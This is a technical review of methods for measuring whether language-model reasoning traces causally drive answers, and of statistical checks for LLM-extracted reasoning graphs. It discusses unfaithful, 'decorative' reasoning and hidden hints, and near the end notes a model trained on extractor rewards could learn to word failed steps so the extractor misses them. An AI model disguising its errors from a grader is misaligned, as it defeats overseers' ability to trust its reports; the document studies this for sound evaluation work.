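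Researchers have to intervene on the model to measure causal dependence. They can hide a step from the model, delete or falsify the step, or restart the model from that point many times and see which answers it reaches.

### Hiding one step from the later ones

*Thought Anchors* gets its links between sentences by hiding one sentence at a time. The method runs the model over a finished trace and records the probability of every possible token at each position. It then runs the model over the same text with attention to one sentence blocked in all layers, so that later tokens can't use it. For each later token, it calculates the *KL divergence* between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows the more they differ. The score for a pair of sentences is the average logarithm of these divergences over the later sentence's tokens.

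In S7, the model writes "52 − 6 = 46". Suppose it gives "6" a probability of 0.98 after the minus sign, but only 0.40 with S6 hidden. If we treat every other token as a single alternative, the divergence is

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.60) = 0.81

If hiding S1, the abandoned list, lowers the probability only to 0.97, the divergence is 0.002. The measure would then correctly rank S6 as a stronger influence on that token than S1.

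The method assumes that token probabilities capture what a sentence means, and that a model still behaves more or less normally with part of its context blocked. *Thought Anchors* therefore compares the scores with a second measure that needs neither assumption. The model replaces a sentence with a different one and continues from there, and the researchers count how often a given later sentence still appears in some form. In 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the two measures agreed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the second measure also captures a sentence's indirect effects.

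Hiding sentences can reveal links between sentences that are far apart. In one trace, the model must find how many binary digits a number has. It first proposes 20, then starts a recheck in sentence 12 and gets 19 by another route. The conflict comes up in sentence 43, and the explanation follows in sentence 66. The scores peaked at the links from 12 to 43 and from 12 to 66. A human annotator might well have drawn the same links. However, the researchers chose this single trace as an illustration.

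### Do the hidden-step scores match the arrows?

Lee and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems. They ranked pairs of steps by the *Thought Anchors* score and checked how well the ranking identified the edges in their own graphs. It did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the one, two or three steps just before it. They conclude that the distance between steps is the main reason the scores and the edges correlate.

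One reading is that the text graph misses the causal structure. Traces repeat content, and a model can take a number from its latest mention. Suppose S5 had read "52 counts the multiples of 15 twice". With S4 hidden, the model could still take the 52 from S5, so S4 would get a low score. But ReasoningFlow draws the arrow from the earliest step with the same content, which is S4, so the arrow would correctly show the structure of the argument but not where the model got the number.

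The score may instead mostly measure how close together two sentences are. Averaging logarithms makes this more likely, because a premise often matters for only one or two tokens, whereas the sentence just before can slightly affect all of them. Suppose S7 has ten tokens, and hiding S6 produces a divergence of 0.81 for the "6" and 0.002 for each of the others. The average logarithm is −5.6. If hiding some neighbouring sentence that supplies only some phrasing produces a divergence of 0.01 for all ten tokens, its average is −4.6. That sentence then ranks above S6, although its total effect is about an eighth as large. Blocking attention also creates a situation that never occurred in training, which *Thought Anchors* lists as a limitation.

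The extracted edges are also an imperfect standard for this test. Gemini drew them, and about a third would probably differ from a person's. Its instructions included a hint that sources are mostly close by, which may have helped the nearest-step rule. Comparing pairs of steps at the same distance would help separate the two readings. For now, the result is weak evidence that text graphs are causally wrong, but it does mean that the scores can't be cited to confirm that the graphs are right.

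### Reliance inside and outside the stated support

Liu and colleagues start from the text graph instead of trying to recover it. For each step, they compare the model's predictions when it is given all the earlier steps, only the step's premises in the graph, or no earlier steps. In every case, the model is also given the question and the part of the step already written. Here are invented probabilities for the same token as before, the "6" in S7.

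| Earlier steps the model sees | Probability of "6" |
|---|---|
| All of them, S1 to S6 | 0.98 |
| The stated premises, S4 and S6 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.30 |

Two KL divergences summarise the differences:

D₁ = KL(all earlier steps ‖ stated premises) = 0.012

D₂ = KL(stated premises ‖ no earlier steps) = 0.963

D₁ measures what the other steps add once the model has the stated premises, and D₂ measures what the premises contribute. Unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), which here is 1.2%. For a whole step or trace, Liu and colleagues sum the divergences over all tokens before dividing.

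The extractor's errors distort the measure. If the extractor misses the arrow from S6, the model is given only S4 in the middle condition, and the probability of "6" might be 0.35. D₁ then rises to 0.939, D₂ falls to 0.006, and unfaithfulness rises to 99%, although the source model has not changed. False arrows lower the unfaithfulness score. An extractor that linked every step to all the earlier ones would make D₁ zero, and every trace would score as perfectly faithful.

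Even a correct graph can produce a high unfaithfulness score when one step repeats another's wording. S3 counts the multiples of 5 and needs no earlier step, so D₂ is zero and any effect of S2 on S3 counts as unfaithful. But S3 repeats S2's wording almost exactly, so S2 makes S3 much easier to predict. In traces from Qwen3-30B, the study's main model, unfaithfulness was 3% to 5% for the final answer and 18% to 26% for the whole trace. Repeated wording may explain some of that gap.

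Liu and colleagues tested the measure with their secret hints. One hint repeated the model's own earlier answer and said that an expert had endorsed it. This raised the answer's unfaithfulness score by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three datasets, while the whole-trace score stayed flat or fell slightly. When the model wrote without a fixed step format, the answer's score rose from 9.2% to 18.5%. With the secret outline of the solution, the whole-trace score rose by 6.9 points on questions that combine facts from several documents, but by only 0.8 points on competition mathematics, which is within the noise.

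In a third condition, the researchers told the model in the prompt that an expert considered the answer wrong, and looked at cases where the model then changed it. The results for Qwen3-30B were too noisy to support many conclusions. For the smaller Ministral 3 8B, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 14.8% to 32.6%.

These results mostly go in the predicted direction, but they are hard to interpret because the hint is in the prompt, whereas D₁ measures reliance on earlier *steps*. If the hint stays in the prompt during scoring, as seems likely, the model can predict the answer well without any steps, which shrinks D₂. Suppose the probabilities in the table applied to the final answer, and the hint raised the last one from 0.30 to 0.90. The hint would then raise unfaithfulness from 1.2% to 42% without changing D₁, only because the written premises had become less necessary. Liu and colleagues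 report the ratio for these tests but not its two parts, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from each.

A low score also doesn't mean that the steps mattered. If the model could already give the answer before the first step, D₁ and D₂ would both be tiny, and their ratio could be anything. Reporting the total along with the ratio would be more informative.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

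In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance by cutting the trace off just before the step and letting the model finish it 50 times, then doing the same just after the step. The step's *advantage* is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 0.1.

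Two very similar sentences from one geometry trace show why the text can mislead. In one, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. In the other, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers then asked language models to rate the importance of each step from the text. The main test used traces from Qwen3-1.7B in its non-thinking mode, where only about 2% of steps were consequential. The researchers scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which guessing would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would not reach 1, because the labels come from a limited number of restarts. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling of 0.5 to 0.65 by using half of the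 restarts to predict the labels given by the other half.

Qwen3.6-27B, the best judge without special training, scored a ninth of that ceiling on problems like those in the training data and a sixth of it on a separate competition set. Training models for the task helped, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. On problems like those in the training data, the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 for these traces and 0.07 to 0.10 for traces that ended in a right answer. Du and colleagues suspect that part of this difference is spurious, because the consequential step in a wrong trace is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

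A frontier model might do better, since the untrained judges improved with size. But the trained judges barely improved, which suggests that the text of a correct solution contains little information about which steps were decisive. An extractor works from the same text, so its graph can't add that information.

Advantage and textual dependence can also disagree when neither is wrong. Suppose the model counts 19 multiples of 5 every time it restarts after S2. Then S3 has zero advantage because the model was going to write it anyway, but the solution still needs the 19. Du and colleagues make this point with logical expressions, where a strong model gets every part right on every attempt. Conversely, S5, where the model notices the double count, could have a large advantage even though it isn't on the path to the answer under the strict minimal-support definition. If the model reached 46 in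 30% of restarts before S5 and 95% of restarts after it, S5 would have an advantage of 0.65.

A graph can also show many connected steps when none of them changed anything. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting which answer to give. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with the cue. The model wrote out its reasoning in both cases, and an extractor could have drawn arrows between the steps.

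### Harder problems make the text matter more

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead take a trace that ended in the right answer, falsify one step, remove everything after it, and have the model continue. If S3 were changed to give 29 multiples of 5, a model that relied on the written step would compute 62 and then 56, while one that didn't would still answer 46, with or without pointing out the mistake.

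The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer.

| Source model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Altering Gemma's own text rarely misled it on easy problems but did so much more often on hard ones. In the original experiment, the researchers altered numbers for the school problems and inserted misleading statements for the other two sets, so the kind of alteration could have explained the difference. To check, they tested the missing combinations. Altered numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school problems and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic, while misleading statements did so in 6.5% and 18.6%. Difficulty increased the effect of both kinds of alteration, though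 much less for statements.

Human checks found the same trend, but it was less steep. Two annotators agreed in all 500 cases on whether the error had carried through to the answer. In a random sample, they judged that it had done so in 0% of cases for school mathematics, 15% for exam questions and 24% for hard reasoning. The automatic labels gave 44% for hard reasoning, partly because the scoring program marked some correct answers as wrong.

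The third model matters most here because it is the only one with reasoning training, and people mostly extract graphs from reasoning models. A false step rarely misled it, and how often this happened did not simply increase with the difficulty of the dataset. Although the model is small and Jia and Mu kept only its longer traces, one shouldn't assume that an arrow in a reasoning model's graph predicts what would happen if the step it starts from were false.

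If a model ignores an error planted in its trace, the original trace may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Jia and Mu stress that they test whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation. A student who knows that 33 + 19 is 52 will get the right answer despite a misprint in the working, and the working may still be a fair account of the method.

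Du and colleagues found a similar trend by restarting models. Nearly all responses to AIME problems had at least one consequential step, and responses to easier problems had fewer. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Every restart lets the model write out its reasoning again, so this result shows that the model can reliably reach the answer through some written reasoning, which it may still need. Du and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

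How hard a problem is depends on the model. In Jia and Mu's experiments, Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets of problems, and altered steps misled it more often on each. A problem that makes a small model rely on its text may therefore be easy for a larger one. Jia and Mu tested no model with 70 billion parameters or more.

### When a text graph is still useful

People often care about the written argument itself. Someone who wants to know whether a proof holds, or whether a diagnosis follows from the findings, needs to see which statements support which. If S4 is false and S7 depends on it, the argument for 46 has a gap, whatever happened inside the model. Lee and colleagues' finding that most errors are not used to support any conclusion also concerns the written argument, so it doesn't establish that those errors had no influence on the model.

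There is also some evidence that the graph can identify steps the model does not need. Liu and colleagues removed all the steps that the graph placed off the path to the answer and had the model answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the remaining steps usually include one that states the result, but it tests the model's behaviour directly.

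A graph can also help researchers decide where to run experiments that need a lot of compute. Restarting a model 50 times at each step of a 456-step trace takes 22,800 continuations. Testing only the steps that lead to the answer would take fewer, but the graph would need to include links for doubts and plans as well as premises. With premise links alone, the researchers would skip S5, the step that identifies the model's mistake.

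## What checks are needed before relying on the graphs?

Errors in an extracted graph range from a skipped sentence to a bias that creates the study's finding, and no single check catches them all. The table lists the checks in a sensible order, from those that take almost no effort to a full rerun of the study.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of every graph | Impossible arrows, skipped text, invented or disconnected steps |
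| A sample that two people annotate from scratch | Wrong or missing labels and arrows |
| The same extractor, run again | Labels that change by chance |
| A different extractor | Habits peculiar to one model |
| A baseline with shuffled labels | Scores that would be high for unrelated graphs |
| Traces with a known graph | Errors that stay the same in every run |
| The final analysis, rerun with each extractor | Conclusions that depend on the extractor |

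### What a program can check

If the schema allows arrows only from earlier text to later text, a cycle proves that at least one arrow is wrong. (Schemas that allow loops have to skip this test.)

Text coverage shows whether the extractor skipped anything. For *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a collection of labelled traces about audio clips, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) told their segmentation model to copy every step word for word, so that joining the steps would reproduce the trace. A program can then list any gaps. Even short gaps are worth checking because they may contain a failed attempt.

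The program should also count the steps that alignment can't place in the trace. A few are probably garbled notation, but the extractor may have invented others.

Isolated nodes need more judgement. In the counting example, S1 is the abandoned list and rightly has no arrows. If S6 had no arrows, the extractor would have missed the link between the 6 multiples of 15 and the subtraction. A useful rule is to flag any isolated node without a failure label and have a person read a few of the flagged nodes.

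Researchers should report how many graphs fail each test, separately for long and short traces and for right and wrong answers, because excluding the failures may leave an unrepresentative sample. Passing is only weak evidence that a graph is accurate, since a graph that highlights the wrong step in pink would still pass.

### Two people, starting from scratch

Only a comparison with human annotation shows whether the labels and arrows are right. Two people should annotate the same traces separately, without seeing the extractor's graph. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict and that this biases human labels towards that verdict. The annotators also shouldn't know whether the trace's answer is correct, or they could introduce the same bias they are supposed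 to detect.

The sample should include enough traces of each length, source model and outcome, because the extractor's error rates may differ between them. With three source models, two length bands and two outcomes, there are 12 groups, so five traces from each give a sample of 60. When averaging over groups, researchers should weight each group by its share of the full dataset.

Annotating 60 long traces in full is a lot of work. Annotators can reduce it by labeling every step as failed or not, but drawing the incoming arrows for only a random selection of steps. This is enough to estimate edge precision and recall, but not to support a claim about paths, such as whether an error reaches the answer, because a path may run through steps whose incoming arrows nobody drew.

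An evaluation should report results for each label, because a good overall score can hide poor results on one of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model that judges answers looks accurate if it accepts nearly all of them and most are right. For the Failed-Step Fraction, the evaluation should report *sensitivity*, the share of failed steps that the extractor marks as failed, and *specificity*, the share of other steps that it leaves unmarked.

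### How large a sample?

Suppose reviewers look at 30 graphs and find 27 acceptable. The usual textbook interval around 90% would run from 79% to 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p the observed share, n the number of graphs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here the interval is 0.855 ± 0.111, or about 74% to 97%. Thirty graphs are therefore too few to distinguish an extractor that fails on one graph in four from one that fails on one in thirty. With 270 acceptable graphs out of 300, the interval narrows to 86% to 93%.

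The calculation assumes that the graphs are a random sample, that one verdict doesn't affect another, and that the reviewers are right. The last assumption is often the weakest. Zhu and colleagues had two people review 50 finished graphs, and both approved 44 of them. The Wilson interval is 76% to 94%, but it describes an approval rate, because the reviewers saw each graph and judged whether it was reasonable.

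Small samples are common in this field. Huang and colleagues report that two models agreed on 91% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures come from only 22 answers about six runs, so the confidence interval for the 91% is 72% to 97%. The interval would be wider if answers about the same run tend to be right or wrong together.

Researchers should also fix the sample size before they start. If they keep annotating until the numbers look good, an ordinary 95% interval may no longer contain the true value 95% of the time, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains. Some methods allow early stopping, but researchers have to choose one in advance.

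### Repeats, a second extractor and shuffled labels

Running the same extractor twice on about 50 traces shows how much the graphs vary by chance. Running a different extractor on those traces, preferably one from another developer, shows how much the graphs depend on the choice of model. Both agreement scores need a random baseline, since Patel's clinical graphs scored 0.466 out of 1 even with randomly shuffled labels.

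The baseline should already get the easy parts right. For failure labels, a program can shuffle the labels within each trace, which keeps the number of failures the same. If two extractors each mark 2 of 10 steps as failed, they will agree on 68% of steps on average by chance. For arrows, a rule that links each step to the one before it is harder to beat than random arrows, because most premises are in nearby steps.

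None of these comparisons detects a consistent mistake. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) used a language model to measure how people phrase requests for advice, and they say in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* that their repeat tests can't detect an extractor that is "stably wrong".

### Traces with a known graph

To find errors that an extractor makes consistently, researchers need traces whose graphs they already know. A program can generate a word problem by choosing quantities and the operations that combine them, then write a solution from the same plan, so every arrow in the graph is known. The program can also insert an abandoned attempt at a chosen point and record which steps belong to it.

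Formal proofs are another source of reference graphs. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, and software can record which earlier results each step uses. A language model then turns the proof into ordinary prose. People should check some of this prose, because the model may drop or add a premise. Finished proofs also contain no dead ends unless someone inserts them. A step may also follow from more than one set of premises.

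Constructed traces are tidier than real ones, so a good score on them is closer to the best case than to average performance. The main advantage of constructed traces is that researchers can change one thing at a time. For example, they can move a premise 5, 20 or 50 steps away from the step that uses it and see how quickly edge recall falls.

The same method can test whether the final answer influences the extractor's failure labels, which could distort the link between failed steps and wrong answers. In the counting trace, the test would change only the number in S8, from 46 to 48, and extract the graph again. The failure labels on S1 to S7 should stay the same. If they change more often than between two runs on the unaltered trace, the answer is influencing the labels. This test needs no human labels and would answer a question that the published studies leave open.

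Baek and colleagues tested their own measure in a similar way. They wrote down 24 predictions, then altered texts so that one property should change. Twenty predictions held, and the results supported five of their six named properties and refuted the sixth. The effects for the five were at least nine times as large as the variation between repeated runs.

### Rerunning the final analysis

Similar graphs can lead to different conclusions, and a conclusion can stay the same even when many arrows change. The last check is therefore to repeat the whole analysis with each extractor, including the exclusions and any correction for errors. Repeating only the final statistic would miss cases where one extractor determines which traces enter the sample.

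It helps to decide beforehand what would count as the same result, such as an effect in the same direction and at least half as large. When Baek and colleagues reran their pipeline with a stricter extractor, the stability of their groupings rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which suggests that extraction noise had blurred a real pattern. A result that weakens with a better extractor is more worrying.

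### Correcting a share for label errors

Suppose an extractor labels 30% of steps as failed, and the human sample shows a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The extractor's share combines the failures it caught with its false alarms. If θ is the true share,

0.30 = 0.85 θ + 0.05 (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

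θ = (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31

The corrected share is about 31%. The change is small because the missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out, but they would not at every value of θ. For example, if the extractor labelled only 10% of steps as failed, the corrected share would be 6%.

The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that people and the extractor label the same steps, and that the error rates in the sample hold in the full dataset. It also treats the rates of 0.85 and 0.95 as exact. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for uncertainty in both rates. If the rates come from 60 failed steps and 140 others, the interval runs from about 27% to 36%, however many traces the extractor labels. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because steps from the same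 trace are not independent. The 200 human labels alone would give 30% plus or minus 6 points, so the machine labels add only a little precision here.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measures how well the extractor separates failed steps from the rest. When it is small, the correction magnifies every error. Having too few human labels also makes the correction unreliable. In the recommendation study, the specificity for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

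Comparisons between groups are even riskier. Suppose the true share of failed steps is 25% both in traces with right answers and in traces with wrong ones, but the extractor's specificity is 0.95 in the first group and 0.88 in the second. It will report 25% and 30%. Correcting both figures with the error rates from the right-answer group gives 25% and 32%, which makes the false difference larger. Correcting each group with its own error rates gives 25% for both.

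This happened with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions, with other models judging their answers. On biology, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Applying the same correction to both models ranked them in the wrong order with apparent confidence. Sensitivity and specificity therefore have to be estimated separately for each group being compared, which is the main reason to stratify the human sample.

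### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* works with any number that people and the extractor can both assign to a trace, such as its Failed-Step Fraction. The extractor processes every trace, people annotate a small random sample, and the difference between them in the sample corrects the average for the rest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form:

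estimate = λ × (extractor's average on the other traces) + average of (human value − λ × extractor's value) in the sample

Suppose the extractor's average fraction is 0.30 on 10,000 traces. On another 100 traces, the extractor averages 0.29 and people average 0.32, a difference of 0.03. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the extractor, and values in between suit an extractor that is only partly informative. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the extractor is biased.

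A better extractor makes estimates more precise for the same number of human labels. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of labels needed falls by roughly R² × 100%, where R² is the share of the variation in human values that the extractor's values explain. If R² is 0.6, 100 annotated traces give about the same precision as 250 would without the extractor.

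The human-labeled sample has to resemble the full dataset. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the true rate differs between the two, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. If the sample contains extra wrong answers, researchers therefore need to make separate estimates for right and wrong answers, then weight each by that group's share of the full dataset. It's also best to treat each whole trace as one observation, an option that *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes, because this accounts for the dependence between steps.

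Related methods extend to regressions. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) warns that treating a model's labels as observed facts can bias the estimated relationship between two variables, and lists prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning as remedies. This concern applies to the link between failed steps and correctness, which Feng and colleagues measured by comparing traces on the same question. A human-labeled sample meant to correct this estimate should therefore include several traces for each question chosen.

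These methods correct averages and relationships across many traces, but they don't fix errors in individual graphs. For example, learning that the average fraction should rise by 0.03 doesn't show which steps were mislabelled. To correct a claim about paths, researchers need people to trace the whole path in the sampled graphs. Edge recall alone isn't enough, because how much a missing edge matters depends on where it is. If the annotation guide doesn't settle whether S4 failed, the corrected share will reflect the annotators' choice.

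### Can agreement between models replace human review?

Zhao, Yan and colleagues used agreement between two models to decide how closely people checked each trace. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus separately marked each step as right or wrong and named the type of error. The researchers chose models from different families to reduce the risk of shared mistakes. If the models disagreed about a trace, two people annotated it, and a third settled any remaining differences. If the models agreed completely, the trace passed, subject to a spot check of 200 such traces.

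In the spot check, two people apparently agreed with each other on more than 95% of the positions of errors and more than 85% of the error types. The researchers take this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable, but two people can agree that a model is wrong. The paper doesn't say how often they overturned the models' labels, which is the figure needed to judge reliability. Even if they had found no faulty trace among the 200, the true rate of faulty traces could be as high as 2%.

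Both models also received the correct answer to each question. They were told not to work backwards from it, but if both did anyway, they would agree on the same false errors. The human reviewers also had the correct answer, so their check was unlikely to reveal this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored this correlation.

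Correlated errors can raise agreement between two extractors while making the labels they agree on less accurate. If each extractor mislabels 10% of steps as failed or not failed, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of steps, and 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. With the same error rates but a correlation of 0.21 between the errors, they agree on 86% of steps, and 3.4% of the agreed labels are wrong.

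Agreement between models is still a good way to direct human effort, because when models disagree, at least one is wrong. People can review every disagreement and a random sample of the steps on which the models agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that errors that are consistent with each other leave no contradiction to detect, so nobody would find the shared errors without that sample.

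### Asking a model to check the labels

A model can also review existing labels. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Annotation Orchestration* on 1,881 messages from online mathematics tutoring. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled the tutors' messages with one of 11 teaching moves, such as giving a hint. The same model or another one then checked each label against the written definitions and kept or changed it.

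| Labels | Average kappa with the reference |
|---|---|
| No check | 0.32 |
| Checked by another model | 0.44 |
| Checked by the same model | 0.64 |

Models did better at checking their own work than another model's, possibly because a different model applies the definitions more or less strictly. Some pairings lowered agreement, but the paper is inconsistent about Claude checking GPT, which it lists both among the pairs that reduce agreement and among those that consistently improve it.

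The reference labels are a larger concern. One author and Gemini labelled the messages, and their shared label became the reference where they agreed. An outside reviewer settled the other 27% without knowing which label came from the model. A model that labels messages the way Gemini does would score well against this reference even where both are wrong. The study supports a second pass as a low-effort way to improve labels, but tutoring messages are short and aren't linked by arrows, so the size of the gain may differ for graphs.

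The extractor's stated reasons may also help find wrong arrows. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify wrong labels of classroom talk from the explanations given with them. It reached an F1 score of 0.83, and the explanations for wrong labels contained far more words like "might" and "could". Liu and colleagues ask their extractor for a reason with each dependency, so a similar classifier could select arrows for people to check. Checking only those arrows would not give the extractor's error rate, because they are not a random sample.

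### How strict the checks should be

| Use | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Browsing traces | Automatic tests, and a link from each node to its text |
| Comparing averages | Also a human sample in each group, correction for errors, and a rerun with a second extractor |
| Scoring single traces | Also evidence that the score is accurate for individual traces |
| Training on the labels | Also known-graph tests, a test of the labels' effects, and new human samples as training proceeds |

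When someone uses a graph to navigate a long trace, the most important check is text coverage, because a reader has no reason to look for a step that the graph omits. A wrong arrow is less serious because the reader can reread any passage that looks odd, which takes a minute or two.

An extractor with mediocre accuracy may be good enough for comparing averages between two groups if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. If they differ, even a very accurate extractor may not be good enough, especially when the difference of interest is only two or three points.

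Scores for single traces are much harder to get right, because errors can't average out across traces. For example, if two 20-step traces on the same problem have four and five failed steps, an extractor with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 would rank them correctly only 58% of the time, assuming independent errors. It would give them the same score 22% of the time and reverse them 20% of the time. Averaging several extractions would help with random errors, but a difference of one step is probably too small to use.

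Using the graphs for training needs the strictest checks because the model will learn the extractor's mistakes along with its correct labels. If the reward depends on having few failed steps, the source model may also learn to write such steps in a way the extractor doesn't recognise. Error rates measured before training would then be out of date, so people have to annotate new traces as the model changes.

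To check their training labels, Zhu and colleagues replaced each step that their method identified as the cause of a failure, had the model redo everything after it, and kept the example only if the new answer was correct. They kept 1,327 of 2,415 mathematics and coding examples, or 55%. Some of those reruns would have succeeded by luck, since the model also rewrites all the later steps. Rerunning from the same point with the original step left in place would show how many.
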